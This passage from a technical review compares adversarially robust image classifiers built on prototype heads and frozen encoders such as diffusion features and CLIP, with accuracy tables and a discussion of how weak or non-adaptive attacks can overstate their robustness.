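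| Adversarial | 83.78% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% |
| AT-HE | 80.28% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% |

Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of Adv-DPNP's robustness. The method adds one to two points of clean accuracy over plain adversarial training and at most one point under AutoAttack. The experiments compare complete methods, so they do not show how much the clean-only update contributes.

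The gain is small even though the prototypes are almost as far apart as they can be. On CIFAR-10, the average angle between a prototype and its nearest rival is 95.3 degrees, compared with 73.9 degrees for the class weights after plain adversarial training. Ten vectors cannot all be more than about 96.4 degrees apart, so spreading the prototypes further would hardly help. The remaining errors must come mainly from how far attacks can move the embeddings.

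Larger models and more data matter much more. The best CIFAR-10 model in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* was a vision transformer trained with 50 million synthetic images. It reached 95.1% clean accuracy and 72.0% under AutoAttack at the same budget.

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also checked whether misleading gradients inflated their results. Increasing PGD from 20 to 500 steps lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 53.3% to 52.5%, and attacking the full training loss instead of cross-entropy changed it by 0.3 points. Accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew, as expected. AutoAttack caused several points more errors than any of these PGD variants, so its result is the one to compare with other work.

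### Wang's prototype module and the attack it needed

Wang adds a prototype module to a published robust model after adversarial training instead of during it. The encoder stays frozen, and only the head is trained, for one or two epochs. For each batch, the module averages the embeddings of images that the original linear layer gives the same label. A learned linear map blends each average with the stored average for that class, and each image then receives the label of the blend nearest its embedding.

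The linear layer's labels are hard choices, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack must use the gradient of a smooth approximation instead. The batch averages also jump when a small change to an image flips its predicted label, and the gradient from before the jump no longer points in a useful direction. Testing with a standard attack would therefore overestimate the module's robustness. Wang saw this in an early version without stored averages, which seemed robust until an attack on the original linear layer defeated it.

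Wang's Mixed Surrogate Attack avoids these obstacles by computing the attack on two substitutes, then giving the altered images to the real module. One substitute is the original linear layer. The other removes the jumps by letting every image contribute to each class average in proportion to its predicted probability for that class. Wang also ran Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, and reported the lowest accuracy across all the attacks.

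On the strongest CIFAR-10 model, the module raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The largest gain in robust accuracy, from 58.0% to 63.6%, came with a drop in clean accuracy from 85.3% to 82.8%. On ImageNet, the full module added 2.3 points for one model, but removing the stored averages reduced that gain to 0.1.

To save computation, Wang tested only a quarter of the CIFAR test images and ran 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100. With 2,500 images, each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly one point, so the smallest gains, such as 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, may be due to chance.

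Training used batches of 64 images, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an image rarely shares its class with another image in a random batch. When it doesn't, the average for its class is just its own embedding. The label can also depend on which other images are in the batch, and Wang did not test an attacker who submits extra images to move the prototypes.

### Frozen diffusion features

A frozen encoder that resisted attack without adversarial training would be far cheaper. In November 2025, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, proposed diffusion models for this role. They mix each image with random noise,

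√a × image + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The noisy image passes through the frozen diffusion model, and the output of one of its inner blocks serves as the embedding. Only a small head, either a linear layer or a self-attention layer, needs training.

The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. A higher noise step means more noise. APGD is a version of PGD that sets the step sizes automatically.

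| Head and noise step | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 50 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 34.1% | 33.4% | 46.0% |
| Attention, 90 | 73.0% | 73.8% | 39.4% | 44.4% | 56.0% |
| Linear, 30 | 77.0% | 77.4% | 49.2% | 40.9% | 5.0% |

Yagoda and colleagues present the attention heads' AutoAttack results as evidence of robustness, but the table gives reasons to doubt them. AutoAttack includes APGD and counts an image as correct only if every attack fails, so accuracy under AutoAttack should not exceed accuracy under APGD. For the attention heads, it is about 12 points higher. Ten steps of PGD have no effect on accuracy, but twenty steps lower it by 28 to 47 points. The AutoAttack scores are also all whole percentages, which suggests a small test sample.

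Random noise can explain part of the apparent robustness. The model draws new noise for every evaluation, so the gradient differs each time. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1, and the noise adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. A single gradient then has the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 100 gradients reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 and gives the right sign 98% of the time.

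The re-evaluation in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* used this kind of averaging, which lowered the accuracy of the first configuration in the table from 46.0% to 17.3%. The team calls the attack simple, so a stronger one might lower the accuracy further. They also tested a linear layer on another frozen diffusion model, with the noise fixed to remove all randomness. That classifier withstood attacks with small budgets better than an ordinary network did, but it was much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Diffusion features therefore have some robustness of their own, but not enough to replace adversarial training.

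Tests of any frozen embedding should likewise use an adaptive attack and average its gradients over every random step. DINOv2 is deterministic when used as a frozen encoder, but a defence that adds noise or random shifts to its input makes the system random. Removing randomness is not enough, as shown by TGA-ZSR's drop in accuracy from 37.93% under PGD to 0.07% under AutoAttack. If accuracy drops sharply when the attack gets more steps, the shorter attack had not converged. If accuracy rises with a larger budget or under a stronger attack, the test is usually faulty.

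### What robust embeddings cost

Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy, sometimes by a lot. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) cites Gen-AF, a method that raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. The best DINOv3-based transformer above has 76.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, about 8 points lower than a linear layer on the frozen base DINOv2 model.

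Fine-grained classes lose the most accuracy when the training data do not cover them. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) tests CLIP encoders fine-tuned with other methods on Tiny ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. On a benchmark of car models, the fine-tuned encoder with the best robust accuracy scored 0.6% under an attack of 4/255. Its clean accuracy was 16.8%, compared with 52.1% for the original CLIP. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes TeCoA as prone to overfitting, which FARE reduces by not using the text encoder. A prototype classifier for a specialised task should therefore use an encoder whose robust training included similar images.

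Adversarial training also takes much more computation. An attack with ten PGD steps adds ten forward and backward passes through the network for every training batch, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. The ImageNet models in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* needed about 20 minutes per epoch on four H100 processors, or about 133 processor-hours for 100 epochs. Fine-tuning an existing encoder can still take far less computation than pretraining. FARE took two epochs on ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) also describes fine-tuning as the cost-effective alternative to adversarial training from scratch.

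*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) instead keeps the pretrained foundation model frozen and combines it with a robust autoencoder, a design that resembles UNICAD's. Training took about 7 hours for CIFAR-10 and 12 hours for a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The combination beat adversarial training of an encoder alone on both clean images and images attacked with PGD.

Robustness also depends on the size and type of attack used in training. AdvFLYP, trained at 1/255, kept 37.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255. On NIGHTS, a large CLIP model trained with FARE scored 65.4% under the ℓ∞ attack it was trained against, but 52.2% under a Euclidean attack. The base-size encoders lost little or no accuracy when the attack changed in the same way, so robustness to one type of attack sometimes carries over to another.

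Tests with other norms can also be too mild. Adv-DPNP, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, kept 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, but that budget is less than a third of the Euclidean length that an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can reach (1.74). Adv-DPNP kept 55.1% accuracy under an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. An ordinary network kept 40.8% under the same attack, which suggests that the attack was weak.

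When captions serve as prototypes, an attacker may be able to alter the text as well as the image. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustness in Both Domains* that altering the text can move CLIP's text embeddings substantially. They fine-tuned the text encoder separately and combined it with robust image encoders, which improved accuracy under text attacks without reducing performance on images.
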